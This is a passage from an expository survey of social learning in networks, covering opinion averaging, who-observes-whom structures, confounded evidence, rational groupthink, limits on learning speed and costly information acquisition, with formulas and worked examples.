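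Mossel and colleagues' model assumes that everyone knows the whole network and makes very complicated inferences, so they offer the results as benchmarks, not predictions.

### People who average their neighbours' opinions

At the other extreme, people may use a simple rule. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, start from a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person begins with a noisy estimate of some quantity, with independent errors. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of their neighbours' latest estimates and possibly their own. The weights stay the same, and people don't adjust for hearing the same information more than once.

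If everyone can hear from everyone else, at least indirectly, and the estimates don't oscillate, people converge on a single estimate. It is a weighted average of the initial ones, and Golub and Jackson call each person's weight in it their influence. If $T_{ij}$ is the weight that person i puts on person j, the influences satisfy

$$s_j=\sum_i s_i\,T_{ij},$$

so people are influential if influential people listen to them. The group's estimate approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence shrinks to zero. Otherwise, one person's error never averages out.

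If attention is mutual and people weigh all their neighbours equally, a person's influence is their share of all the connections in the network. Suppose everyone averages their own opinion with a celebrity's, and the celebrity weighs everybody equally. The celebrity's influence is then about one third however large the group, so the final estimate of a million people is only as accurate as the average of nine independent opinions.

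A person who gets only a little attention from everyone else can still determine what they all come to believe, if that attention isn't mutual. Suppose everybody puts a weight of 10 percent on a television commentator's opinion. If the commentator puts a weight of one half on the public's opinions, the commentator's initial opinion has a weight of one sixth in the final consensus. If the commentator listens to nobody, everyone ends up with the commentator's initial opinion.

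In general, a population fails to learn the truth if a group of limited size keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention, directly or indirectly. Golub and Jackson also describe networks that fail even without such an obvious group, because some people get far more attention than they give, or because small groups pay too little attention to everyone else.

Stubborn people therefore have opposite effects in the two models. A farmer who persists with an unpopular crop gives Bala and Goyal's farmers new harvests to learn from. In Golub and Jackson's model nobody sees results, so a person who won't listen only pulls others towards their initial error. Rational people who act once are also harder to mislead than people who average others' opinions. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008) found in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* that, if signals are unbounded, a small group prevents learning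 only if infinitely many others learn from nobody else.

Golub and Jackson's condition assumes that everyone starts with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (a 2016 draft) finds that networks meeting the condition may still fail if many people start without an opinion. The final estimate may then reflect only a fraction of the available signals. The condition also depends on fixed weights. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), which does not impose a fixed updating rule, influence depends much more on the quality of a person's signal than on how many neighbours they have.

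Some experimental evidence suggests that prominence is dangerous. In *Learning in Networks* (2023), participants saw a private signal, guessed the state, and then revised their guesses after seeing those of their neighbours. A wrong consensus was more likely to persist in a network with a royal family than in one with random links or one divided into communities, as averaging predicts.

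## Who observes whom: how the network loses or saves information

A farmer deciding on a new crop has usually seen what some relatives and neighbours planted, not what every earlier farmer did. In economics, a person's neighbourhood is the set of earlier people whose actions they see. Acemoglu and colleagues added neighbourhoods to the standard model, in which people act one after another, once each. In their version, who sees whom may be random. Everyone knows the probabilities and whose actions they see themselves, but they don't know which actions other people saw.

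### When everyone depends on the same few people

Suppose everyone after the tenth person sees only the first ten. The millionth person then has at most eleven signals to go on, and there is a fixed chance that these mislead. More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues proved that a crowd fails to learn the truth if, for some number K, the chance that person n sees either nobody or only people among the first K does not shrink to zero as n grows.

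If signals are unbounded, avoiding this condition is enough for asymptotic learning. The proof starts from the fact that people can do as well as the most accurate person they see by copying that person. They do strictly better if they instead follow their own signal when it is strong enough to overrule what they saw, which sometimes happens with unbounded signals. As long as people keep seeing someone reasonably recent, these improvements add up and the probability of error approaches zero.

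With uniform private beliefs, the improvement has a simple form. If the only person you see is wrong with probability e, you are wrong with probability

$$e(1-e).$$

Person 1 is wrong 25 percent of the time. If everyone sees only the person just before them, person 2 is wrong 18.75 percent of the time and the hundredth person about 1 percent. If everyone instead sees one earlier person picked at random, the crowd still learns the truth eventually, but the hundredth person is wrong about 10 percent of the time and the millionth about 5 percent. A randomly picked person tends to have acted long ago, so their choice draws on a much shorter chain of observations.

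The condition can fail in networks that look harmless. Suppose that person n sees each earlier person with the same small probability, set so that everyone sees three people on average. However long the line, about 5 percent of people then see nobody and have only their own signal. The crowd does learn if the average number of people seen grows like any positive power of n.

A prominent group does not prevent learning here as long as people also see somebody recent. A royal family can prevent it among Bala and Goyal's farmers, but rational people know that everyone else has been watching the same group and take this into account.

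### Not knowing whose action it was

In Smith and Sørensen's *Rational Social Learning by Random Sampling*, people see a sample of earlier actions without knowing who took them, so they can't allow for one person turning up too often in later people's samples. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, learning fails in this setting whenever that happens.

Suppose that everyone sees the actions of person 1 and one other earlier person, picked at random, but doesn't know which action is whose. Then it can't be true that almost everyone is right. If it were, the other person would almost certainly be right, so when person 1 was wrong, later people would almost always see one adoption and one rejection. They would see this whether person 1 wrongly rejected in state H or wrongly adopted in state L, so they would have to fall back on their own signals, which are sometimes wrong. If they knew which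 action was person 1's, they would ignore it and copy the other.

Anonymous samples needn't be harmful if nobody is overrepresented. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Banerjee and Fudenberg in which people in a very large population each see a representative sample of the population. Under mild conditions, the population learns if each sample contains at least two people.

### Isolated people

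When signals are bounded, limiting what people see usually doesn't help. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that learning fails if nobody sees more than one person, or if everyone sees a fixed number of earlier people picked at random. In the simple binary model with a signal accuracy of 0.7, a single earlier action is no more accurate than a person's own signal, so people who see only one action are right 70 percent of the time, no matter how many others have already decided.

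They also found an exception in which occasional isolated people are enough for the crowd to learn the truth, even though signals are bounded. Person n sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees everyone who came before. On average, about five of the first hundred people are isolated, and about 14 of the first million.

Isolated people help in the same way as the independent people Peres and colleagues studied. Later people can tell whether a cascade is wrong by counting dissenters. If the nth person is isolated with probability 1/n, the probabilities add up to infinity, so isolated people never stop arriving, but they become so rare that their own mistakes hardly matter. If the probability is 1/n², fewer than two people are isolated on average in the whole endless line, which is not enough for this to work.

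This recovery is slow, with an even chance that nobody between the 1,000th and the 2,000th person is isolated. Peres and colleagues found that, at a signal accuracy of 0.7, the best share of independent people is about 24 times as large as the share who are isolated here.

Isolated people can observe others, as long as what they see never outweighs the strongest private signal. It does matter that they are chosen by chance. Suppose the isolated people are always the 1st, 10th, 100th and so on. Everyone else would still learn, but the people in those positions would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so the chance that person n is right would not converge to 1. Whether this counts as a failure depends largely on how learning is defined. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that isolated people in fixed positions are good enough if the test is whether the majority is right. In 2021 they listed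 as an open question whether any fixed network passes the stricter test with bounded signals.

### People on a grid

Missing links can also leave people isolated. *Multidimensional Social Learning* (Arieli and Mueller-Frank, 2019) places people on a grid instead of a line. People closer to the corner where the grid starts act earlier. Each person has an independent probability q of being linked to each adjacent person who acted before them, and sees the actions of everybody they can reach through a chain of links.

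On a two-dimensional grid, most people have two neighbours they might observe, each with probability q, so they see nobody with probability (1−q)². That is 1 percent when q = 0.9 and one in ten thousand when q = 0.99. As q approaches 1, the share of people who eventually choose correctly also approaches 1, for any informative signals. But if q is exactly 1 and signals are bounded, all later people may choose wrongly with positive probability.

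The two cases differ sharply because when every link is in place, nobody is isolated, and cascades form as they do in a line. When a few links are missing, a small but constant share of people are isolated and reveal their own signals. Raising q makes these people rarer but lets more of the others see them, and on an infinite grid there are always enough of them for the others to learn from.

This doesn't work on a line, where a missing link cuts off everyone after it from everyone before it, and each separate stretch can start its own cascade. On a grid, information can usually get around a gap.

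In this model, people's neighbourhoods depend on one another. If nobody next to you sees you, nobody sees you at all. Acemoglu and colleagues' theorems assume independent neighbourhoods, while Lobel and Sadler (2015) allow any joint distribution of neighbourhoods that everyone knows.

### Evidence that arrives more than once

These networks lose information when people copy others instead of using their own signals. They can also lose it when everyone uses their signal fully, because the same evidence reaches a later person by several routes.

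People who can see where the shared evidence came from can correct for it. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with uniform private beliefs, in which persons 2 to 7 each see only person 1, and person 8 sees all seven. If person 1 and three of the others reject and the other three adopt, rejections lead four to three, yet person 8 should be 96 percent confident in H.

People who saw person 1 reject would probably reject too, whatever the state. Each does so 94 percent of the time in state L and 56 percent in state H, so their rejections are weak evidence. Adopting after seeing a rejection takes a strong signal and is seven times as likely in state H as in state L. If person 1 had adopted and the others' choices had stayed the same, person 8's confidence in H would be only 4 percent. Person 1's choice therefore counts as evidence against the action person 1 took, because six other people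 have already taken it into account.

Confounding occurs when a person can't make this correction because they don't see the shared source. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, isolate this problem by removing the others. In their model, signals follow a bell curve, and each person's action is the probability they assign to H, so it reveals exactly what they believe. Everyone knows the whole network. If each person saw everyone before them, or even just the person immediately before them, no information would be lost.

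In this model, a rational person starts with the log-odds from their own signal and adds each neighbour's log-odds, multiplied by a weight that is lower when the neighbours' errors overlap. The weights depend on the network but not on how accurate the signals are. Dasaratha and He also proved that the resulting belief is exactly as accurate as if the person had seen only some number r of independent signals. This number, which can be a fraction, allows comparison of any two positions in any two networks.

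### The diamond

The smallest example, which Dasaratha and He call a diamond, has four people. Persons 2 and 3 both see person 1, and person 4 sees persons 2 and 3 but not person 1. If λᵢ is the log-odds from person i's own signal, person 2's belief is λ₁ + λ₂ and person 3's is λ₁ + λ₃.

If person 4 also saw person 1, they could combine all four signals by adding the beliefs of persons 2 and 3, subtracting person 1's and adding their own signal. In the diamond they don't, so they can't tell how much of their neighbours' agreement comes from person 1. If they give both neighbours full weight, they count person 1's signal twice. Giving each half weight counts it once but undervalues what persons 2 and 3 found out themselves.

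If a person's belief puts weight $w_j$ on person j's signal, it is as accurate as

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

independent signals. The table applies this to person 4, who always gives their own signal a weight of 1.

| Weight on each neighbour | Resulting weight on signal 1 | Resulting weight on signals 2 and 3 | Worth in signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.60 |
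| 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.57 |

The best weight is 2/3, which gives person 4 the equivalent of 11/3 signals instead of 4. If one signal makes a person right 70 percent of the time, person 4 is right 84.2 percent of the time in the diamond and 85.3 percent if they also see person 1.

That is a small loss, but it grows quickly with the number of people in the middle. Suppose that m people each see person 1, and that the last person sees those m but not person 1. The last person's accuracy is

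$$r=1+\frac{4m}{m+1},$$

which is 11/3 when m = 2, 4.6 when m = 10 and 4.96 when m = 100. It never reaches 5. If the hundred people in the middle had not seen person 1, the last person would have had 101 signals.

Each of the hundred people forms a belief from their own signal and person 1's. When the last person, who doesn't see person 1's signal, averages these beliefs, the hundred people's own errors almost cancel, but person 1's error remains. The result is roughly the average of the truth and person 1's signal, so its error is about half that of a single signal. It would take four independent signals to halve the error, so the hundred beliefs are worth about four signals, and the last person's own signal makes five. Similarly, to an observer who hasn't read a particular newspaper article, a thousand people who all read it before making their own inquiries can be worth less than four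 people who didn't.

### Generations

In many organisations, new arrivals learn mainly from the cohort just before them, as junior doctors learn from senior ones. Dasaratha and He model this as generations of K people, each of whom sees the actions of the whole previous generation and nobody else. Every member of a generation has the same information from the past and differs from the others only by one private signal. If their accuracy is r signals, the errors they share therefore account for r − 1 of it, and averaging over K people shrinks only the private part. The next generation's accuracy is

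$$r'=1+\frac{r^2}{r-1+1/K}.$$

With K = 10, accuracy starts at 1, rises to 11 in the second generation, and is only 13 in the third, although 21 signals would be available. As r grows, the gain per generation settles down to 2 − 1/K, which is always less than two signals. The share of all signals that people end up using is

$$\frac{2K-1}{K^2}.$$

With generations of ten people, the network preserves the equivalent of 1.9 of the ten new signals in each generation, or 19 percent. The share is 75 percent with generations of two and about 2 percent with generations of a hundred. When generations have ten people, a person in the fiftieth generation has the equivalent of about 103 signals out of a possible 491.

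How much this matters depends on how strong the signals are. If each signal is right 70 percent of the time, 103 signals leave practically no doubt. If each is right only 51 percent of the time, the fiftieth generation is right 60 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent if it had all 491 signals. Dasaratha and He prove that a network that uses a larger share of signals gives higher total welfare if signals are weak enough and the welfare of later people counts almost as much as that of early ones.

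Seeing fewer people doesn't necessarily make things worse. Suppose that everyone sees d members of the previous generation, and that any two people in the same generation have c of them in common. The gain per generation is then

$$1+\frac{d^2-d}{d^2-d+c}.$$

People gain more information per generation when they each observe more people, and less when they observe more of the same people. With three people per generation, if each observes a different pair from the previous generation, they eventually gain the equivalent of 5/3 of a signal per generation, the same as if everyone observed all three. If everyone observes the same two people, they gain only 3/2, however large the generation is.

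Looking further back helps only a little. If the third generation sees the first two, it can subtract what the second learned from the first and recover every signal. But the fourth generation sees only the second and third, so it can't correct for what the third learned from the first. Dasaratha and He proved that the gain stays below four signals per generation, however large the generations are and however many of them people see.

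These formulas require a regular pattern of links. In simulations with a hundred people per generation and randomly drawn links, after the first few dozen generations nobody gained more than two signals per generation. Dasaratha and He have not settled whether some irregular network could let everyone gain more than two, or what happens when people don't know the exact network.

### Friendships on 100 campuses

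To see how much confounding a real network might have, Dasaratha and He used September 2005 friendship data from the first 100 American campuses on Facebook. They included only undergraduates due to graduate between 2006 and 2009. The networks ranged from 471 students at Caltech to 26,748 at Penn State, and students had 70 friends on average.

Dasaratha and He calculated how well these students would learn from one another, but did not observe any actual learning. They put the students on each campus in a random order and assumed that each has one signal and sees the beliefs of the friends who come earlier. They computed how many signals each student's belief would be equivalent to if students reasoned perfectly rationally, divided that number by the number of signals that had arrived by then, and averaged over students. They did this for 1,000 random orders per campus, and the order made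 little difference.

The share of signals used ranged from 26 to 75 percent across campuses and averaged 47 percent. Some signals are lost because no chain of friends connects the student to their source. Among signals that could have reached the student, the average loss was 30 percent, due to confounding.

Campuses tended to use a larger share of their signals when students' friends were also friends with each other. The correlation with this tendency, called clustering, was 0.77, or 0.85 when only reachable signals counted. If you know all your friends' friends, you can see which sources your friends share and correct for them. A close-knit campus may also cut students off from distant signals, which probably explains why the first correlation is weaker.

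The calculation assumes that each student knows the complete network and the order in which everyone acted, which no real student does. It therefore measures how much information people who reason perfectly would lose because of the shape of a friendship network, and real students would presumably lose more. It also assumes that friends see each other's exact beliefs. If they saw only a choice between two options, they would lose further information, because a choice reveals less than an exact belief.

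### Mentors and silos

Confounding can be removed if each newcomer sees the actions of the whole previous generation and one member of that generation, a mentor, also tells them the mentor's own private signal. The newcomer subtracts that signal from the mentor's belief to get the information that the whole previous generation shared, then subtracts this shared information from everyone else's belief to get each of their signals. In generations of ten, this raises the long-run share of signals used from 19 to 100 percent.

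This works so well because everyone in the previous generation had the same background information, so one honest mentor can account for all of it. Dasaratha and He mention a field study in which encouraging salespeople to ask their peers for advice greatly improved their performance. This fits the paper's explanation, but the salespeople may simply have learned better ways to sell.

An organisation can also prevent confounding by keeping groups apart. Suppose each generation has ten workers and one executive. Workers see only the previous workers in their own group, or silo, while the executive sees all previous workers. Different silos never share a source, so the executive can add up what their workers know without counting anything twice. The table shows how many signals each person eventually gains per generation.

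| How the ten workers are divided | Gain for a worker | Gain for the executive |
|---|---|---|
| One group of ten | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Two groups of five | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Five pairs | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten separate workers | 1.0 | 10.0 |

Splitting the workers into pairs reduces what each of them would otherwise learn by about a fifth and roughly quadruples what the executive learns. Pairs are the best arrangement if the executive's learning counts for at least as much as one worker's but less than twice as much. If it counts for more than twice as much, separating the workers completely is best.

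Silos, like Sgroi's guinea pigs, work because some people give up information so that others get independent evidence. But the executive must be able to observe every silo, and the model leaves out any gains from workers cooperating on the work itself. If the workers' own decisions matter most, the organisation does better to let them all observe one another.

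## Groups whose members act again and again

In most of the models so far, each person gets a single private signal. Doctors in a hospital, by contrast, treat the same illness month after month, see how their own patients do, and notice what their colleagues prescribe. Given enough patients, each of them would find the better treatment alone, so the group will eventually find it too, but possibly after a long delay.

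### Why neighbours end up agreeing

Suppose first that people act repeatedly but receive no new signals. They tend to agree in the end, but they needn't be right.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior, and each knows the other's probability for an event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then the two probabilities must be equal. But people who agree may still know less than they would if they pooled their evidence. Suppose two people each see one of two tossed coins and have to say how likely it is that the coins match. Both say 50 percent whatever they see, so they will always agree, although they could work out the answer by telling each other what they saw.

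Gale and Kariv (2003) studied people in a network who see only their neighbours' actions. According to *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025), they showed that everyone eventually settles on the same action. This happens because, in the long run, people do at least as well as anyone they can copy. Acemoglu and colleagues' proof also relies on this principle, called the imitation principle.

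Suppose Ann sees Bob, Bob sees Carol and Carol sees Ann. Ann does at least as well as Bob, who does at least as well as Carol, who does at least as well as Ann, so all three do equally well. Ann therefore can't keep choosing differently from Bob while thinking her own action strictly better, because she would then be doing better than he does.

The shared action can still be wrong. If three people all see one another's actions and each has one signal with an accuracy of 0.7, they follow their own signals in the first round and the majority from then on. In 21.6 percent of cases, they permanently agree on the wrong action. Mossel and colleagues' egalitarian networks avoid this outcome only because they contain so many people.

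### Measuring the speed of learning

Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, let everyone receive a new private signal in every period. People also see all earlier actions, and choose whichever action is best for the current period. Since everybody eventually learns the truth, the question is how quickly their mistakes die out. The chance that a person errs in period t shrinks roughly like

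$$e^{-rt},$$

where r is the learning rate. For someone who learns alone from binary signals, r is −log(2√(p(1−p))), or 0.087 at p = 0.7, so in the long run the chance of a mistake falls by about 8 percent per period.

If n people share their signals, each sees n signals per period and learns n times as fast. With ten people, the chance of a mistake falls by 58 percent per period.

If people see only one another's actions, adding more people to the group hardly helps. Harel and colleagues proved that with normally distributed signals, a group of any size learns less than four times as fast as one person alone. Four people who share their signals will therefore eventually make fewer mistakes than a million who only watch one another. For other distributions, the limit may differ from four, but it never depends on the size of the group.

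### How a wrong consensus lasts

Suppose the state is H, but misleading early signals have led everyone to reject. After each period in which nobody dissents, each person infers that the others' signals don't strongly favour H, and so needs even stronger evidence of their own before adopting.

The amount of evidence people require before dissenting settles between two extremes. If everyone needed overwhelming evidence, conformity would reveal little, so nobody would have reason to demand that much. If everyone needed hardly any, continued conformity would be strong evidence for L, and people would demand more.

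With normal signals, the balance can be calculated exactly. Call the average evidence for H that a person would have gathered by now their expected evidence. In a group of n, a person stays with the wrong consensus if their actual evidence falls short of this by more than

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt n+1}.$$

A person acting alone errs only if their evidence falls short by 100 percent, so that it points the wrong way overall. In a group of 100, a shortfall of 18 percent is enough, which takes much less bad luck.

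The chance of a given shortfall dies out at a rate proportional to its square. For one person with an 18 percent shortfall, that is about a thirtieth of the rate for someone alone. All hundred people must fall short at the same time, and their signals are independent, so the rate is a hundred times higher than that, or about 3.3 times the rate for one person alone. In general the multiple is

$$n\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt n+1}\right)^2=\frac{4n}{(\sqrt n+1)^2},$$

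which approaches 4 as the group grows. Since a mistake by the whole group is also a mistake by each member, nobody in the group can learn faster than this.

| People | Shortfall that keeps a person in a wrong consensus | Fastest possible learning from actions | Learning from shared signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 67% | 1.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 48% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 18% | 3.3 | 100 |
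| 10,000 | 2% | 3.9 | 10,000 |

The last two columns give multiples of the rate for one person alone. The third column gives only an upper limit, so actual groups may learn more slowly. In *Learning Through Imitation*, a laboratory test of this set-up by Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), groups of eight did no better than groups of four when participants saw only each other's actions.

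Harel and colleagues call this phenomenon rational groupthink. If a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's own signals almost certainly come to strongly favour the correct action, so each member would choose correctly if they had never seen the others' actions. In the simple binary model, by contrast, the people who start a wrong cascade do so because their signals are misleading, and those signals never change.

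### What the long-run rate leaves out

A learning rate describes learning in the long run, and a large group can do much better than a small one early on. Suppose a thousand people each receive one signal per period that is correct with probability 0.7. Their first actions reveal a thousand signals, so from the second period on they are almost certain to be right. Four people who share their signals need 250 periods to see a thousand.

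The loss appears early when individual signals are weak. Harel and colleagues considered normal signals that become noisier as the group grows, so that the whole group's signals in one period are always as informative as a single signal that is right 84 percent of the time. They proved that, for any fixed number of periods after the first, everyone in a large enough group almost certainly repeats the first period's majority action throughout.

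That first majority is right about 79 percent of the time. If the members pooled their signals, they would be right 84 percent of the time in the first period and 99.9 percent by the tenth. Instead, they are still right only about 79 percent of the time in the tenth period, because no member's own signals are strong enough to outweigh the first period's choices.

### Patient people in any network

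In Harel and colleagues' model, people care only about the current period and all see one another. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2023), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, showed that the limit remains even when people are patient, and so might take an action they think worse in order to draw more information out of others later. Their result holds for any degree of patience short of valuing all periods equally, and for any finite network in which a chain of observation leads from everyone to everyone else. It covers every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of behaviour in which nobody could gain by changing only their own plan.

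They first extend the imitation principle to patient people. Suppose each period counts δ times as much as the one before. Anyone can copy a neighbour's last action and repeat it for ever, so the expected loss from their current action can't exceed the neighbour's expected loss in the previous period by more than a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

With δ = 0.9, this factor is ten. When mistakes become exponentially rarer over time, a fixed factor only delays learning by a fixed amount and doesn't change its rate. Each person therefore learns at least as fast as anyone they observe. Chains of observation connect everyone in both directions, so they all learn at the same rate.

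Suppose this common rate were very high. People's actions would then be extremely reliable, and the evidence in the record of actions would grow very quickly. But each person's private evidence can grow only at a limited rate, because signals in this model are bounded. The record would soon outweigh anyone's signals, as in a cascade, and could no longer improve at the supposed rate. The learning rate therefore has a limit, which Huang and colleagues put at twice the log-likelihood ratio of the strongest possible signal.

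Experimenting to gain information for later doesn't prevent this, because as people grow confident, the expected loss from experimenting eventually outweighs the value of what they might learn. If a correct action is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and δ is 0.9, the argument implies that nobody who is more than 95.2 percent sure of the state takes an action they think is worse.

With signals that are right 90 percent of the time, a group can learn at most 8.6 times as fast as one person alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that a thousand people can't learn faster than ten who share their signals, so at least 99 percent of the information is wasted. The limit is higher for weaker signals, at about 19 times one person's rate when signals are right 70 percent of the time and about 400 times when they are right 51 percent of the time.

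People whom nobody observes can escape the limit. If 99 people work alone and one more watches them all, the observer's learning rate is proportional to the number of people watched, as it is for the executive who watches separate silos. Each of the 99 learns only as fast as a person working alone. Huang and colleagues proved that in any finite network, at least one person is subject to the limit.

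They also calculated exact probabilities for the early periods when short-sighted people stand in a line and each sees the neighbour on either side. In each of the first ten periods, people in the middle of the line are wrong more often than members of a group of five who share their signals. This holds for every signal accuracy they tried, from 0.6 to 0.9, and for lines of any length.

The comparison is less striking in the first few periods because information takes time to travel along a line. By period t, at most t² signals can have influenced a person's action, while five people who share their signals have seen 5t. The people in the line can't be better informed until the sixth period. By the tenth, up to 100 signals could have reached each of them, yet they still do worse than people who have seen 50. The calculation doesn't cover patient people, whose early welfare can't currently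 be analyzed, according to Huang and colleagues.

### When a planner dictates behaviour

The information externality suggests that a planner who could tell everyone how to act might remove the limit. Brandl proved that this is impossible if the planner cares about the slowest learner. Whatever the network and whatever rules people follow, at least one person learns no faster than a fixed rate, which in the binary case is

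$$(2p-1)\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This limit is always less than four times the rate at which one person learns alone. Since everyone in a connected network learns at the same rate in equilibrium, it also tightens Huang and colleagues' limit, from 19 times the rate for one person to 3.9 times at p = 0.7, and from 400 times to just under 4 times at p = 0.51.

The proof shows that if members learn too fast, they dissent too rarely to guarantee that the group corrects a shared mistake. Suppose everyone learned faster than the limit. If the state is L and everyone is rejecting, dissent must then be extremely rare, because each dissent is a mistake. The signals that would trigger dissent are more likely in state H, but only by a limited factor per period. If dissent is rare enough in state L, it must therefore be so rare in state H that there is some chance nobody ever dissents. The group would then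 reject for ever in state H, so it wouldn't be learning at all.

A planner can come very close to the limit if there are enough people. When everyone sees everyone else's actions, the planner can have people follow their own signals if those signals favour one state almost as strongly as they would on average if that state were true. Otherwise, people copy the previous period's majority. Those who follow their own signals are rarely wrong, and the majority is reliable because most people's evidence is strong enough to act on independently. At p = 0.75, everyone in a large group can learn almost 3.8 times as fast as someone alone.

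Selfish people wouldn't follow this rule, because each of them could learn faster by always copying the majority. A planner who accepts that some people will never learn can do far better for the rest. If half of a group always follow their latest signal, they keep making the wrong choice 30 percent of the time at p = 0.7, but the other half learn from all of those signals and learn faster as the group grows.

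Brandl showed that when people can see their neighbours' signals as well as their actions, the limit on the equilibrium learning rate rises at most in proportion to the largest number of people anyone observes, counting themselves. In a town where nobody observes more than ten people, the learning rate still has a limit that doesn't depend on the town's population.

The limit also depends on each state having only one best action. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments, each sold in two identical brands. They could prescribe the treatment they think best and use the brand to show colleagues which treatment their latest signal favored. Because the brands are identical, this doesn't make the treatment any less effective, and the group learns as fast as if its members shared their signals. When everyone sees everyone else, selfish doctors have no reason to abandon such a code once it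 is in use.

These results put a low limit on how much a group can gain from watching one another's actions, but they don't establish whether it gains anything in the long run. Brandl lists it as an open problem whether any network has an equilibrium in which everyone learns faster than they would alone. Huang and colleagues note that the answer is unknown even for two short-sighted people who observe each other. Harel and colleagues conjecture that people would learn faster if they gave their own signals more weight than Bayes' rule allows.

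## Too little investigation, too little trial, too much waiting

In the models so far, people receive their signals without effort and act when their turn comes. In practice, a doctor has to spend time reading clinical trials, somebody has to be the first to try a new drug, and most people can put off deciding. Each of these facts gives people another way to leave the work of learning to others.

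### Nobody buys what they can copy

Suppose people in the simple binary model have to pay for their signals. A signal is right 70 percent of the time, and a correct decision is worth 1. Person 1 would be right half the time without a signal, so they buy one if it costs less than 0.2.

If person 1 adopts, an h signal would make person 2 more confident in adopting, and an ℓ signal would only cancel person 1's signal, leaving adopting as good as rejecting. Adopting is a best choice either way, so person 2 won't pay any positive price for a signal. Person 3 knows this and faces the same choice. Everyone copies person 1 and is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for late deciders when signals are free.

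When only person 1 buys a signal, the group loses far more from mistakes than it saves on signals. At a price of 0.01 per signal, a line of 100 people then makes 30 mistakes on average. If people instead kept buying until the signals favored one action by five, they would spend about 0.12 in total and make 4.9 mistakes on average.

Watching others can even make decisions less accurate than if everyone had decided alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues show this by adding a little noise to what people see. Suppose everyone after person 1 relies on the same report of what person 1 did, and the report is wrong 5 percent of the time. Copying is then right 68 percent of the time. Buying a private signal would raise this to 70 percent, so nobody buys one if it costs more than 0.02. People still come out ahead, because they save more by not buying the signal than they lose in accuracy.

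### How cheap information has to be

Unbounded signals no longer guarantee that a crowd finds the truth if every signal costs at least some fixed positive amount. Someone who is already 99 percent sure would gain only 0.01 from learning the truth. If even the cheapest signal costs more than that, nobody investigates once the social belief reaches 99 percent, and the crowd may be stuck with the wrong action.

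Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, studied people who estimate a quantity and choose how precise a signal to buy. Public information keeps improving without limit only if the first bit of precision costs practically nothing. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a simplified version in which each estimate reveals the signal behind it. Suppose that public information starts with a precision of 1, that each further unit of precision costs 0.01, and that people lose the squared error of their estimate. Person 1 then minimises

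$$\frac{1}{1+r}+0.01\,r,$$

where r is the precision they buy. The best choice is 9 units, which brings the total to 10. At that point another unit is worth no more than it costs, so nobody else ever buys any, and everyone's average squared error stays at 0.1. A thousand people who cared about their total loss would have person 1 buy about 315 units. Their combined loss, including the cost of the signal, would fall from about 100 to 6.3.

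If the cost instead rises with the square of the precision, a small amount of precision costs almost nothing, so everyone buys a little. Public precision then grows without limit, but only in proportion to the cube root of the number of people, as in Vives's model with noisy sales figures.

Mueller-Frank and Pai (2016), in *Social Learning with Costly Search*, reached a similar conclusion for people who have no private signals but can test products before choosing. In a simple case of their model, there are two phones, A and B, each equally likely to be good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). The first test is free. The second costs each person a different amount, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which only that person knows.

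Suppose person 1 tests A and finds it bad. They test B if that costs less than 1/2. If they end up with A anyway, person 2 learns from their own free test that A is bad, but can't tell whether person 1 skipped B or found it bad too. The chance that B is good is now 1/3, so person 2 tests it only if the cost is below 1/3. The nth person's limit is 1/(n+1), and the chance that a good B is still undiscovered after n people is

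$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The crowd therefore finds the better phone eventually, but after 99 people there is still a 1 percent chance that it hasn't. If the costs were spread between 0.1 and 1, people would stop testing once B's chance of being good approached 10 percent, and a good B would remain undiscovered forever in one case out of nine. Mueller-Frank and Pai proved that eventual learning depends on whether some people have costs arbitrarily close to zero, however rare those people are.

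*Herding with costly information* (Ali, 2018) shows that how informative this cheap information must be depends on the choice people face. If every change in belief changes the best action, as when people estimate a number, any informative signal is enough. If people choose between a few actions, a weak signal can't change the mind of someone who is nearly certain, so that person won't pay for it. The crowd then needs signals that are arbitrarily cheap for some people and strong enough to overturn any belief short of certainty.

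This doesn't require any single signal to be unbounded. In one of Ali's examples, people can choose from an endless list of tests. Test number 1,000 costs a thousandth and rarely produces evidence of 999 to 1, while test number 10,000 costs a tenth as much and can produce evidence ten times as strong, though even more rarely. However confident the crowd is, some cheap test could produce evidence strong enough to overturn its view.

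Ali also considered a planner who sees everyone's signals. If signals are bounded but free, the planner learns the truth, while selfish people may not. If every signal costs at least some fixed amount, even the planner eventually stops buying them, unless the planner values the future as much as the present.

### Rewards for being different and for finding proof

Even a weak signal is useful to someone who is undecided between two actions. *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2026) studies rewards that can make people undecided again. Besides the value of a correct decision, each person receives a reward of k times the share of earlier people who chose the other action. While everyone copies the popular action, the reward for the unpopular one grows. Eventually the next person may be so close to indifferent that a signal is worth buying.

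The table gives their results for signals that are right two thirds of the time and cost 0.05 each.

| Strength of the reward (k) | Chance that the final social belief favours the wrong state | Average number of signals bought |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.11 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.11 to 0.46 | 20% | 3.6 |
| 0.46 to 0.74 | 11% | 7 |
| above 0.74 | 6% | 10.6 |

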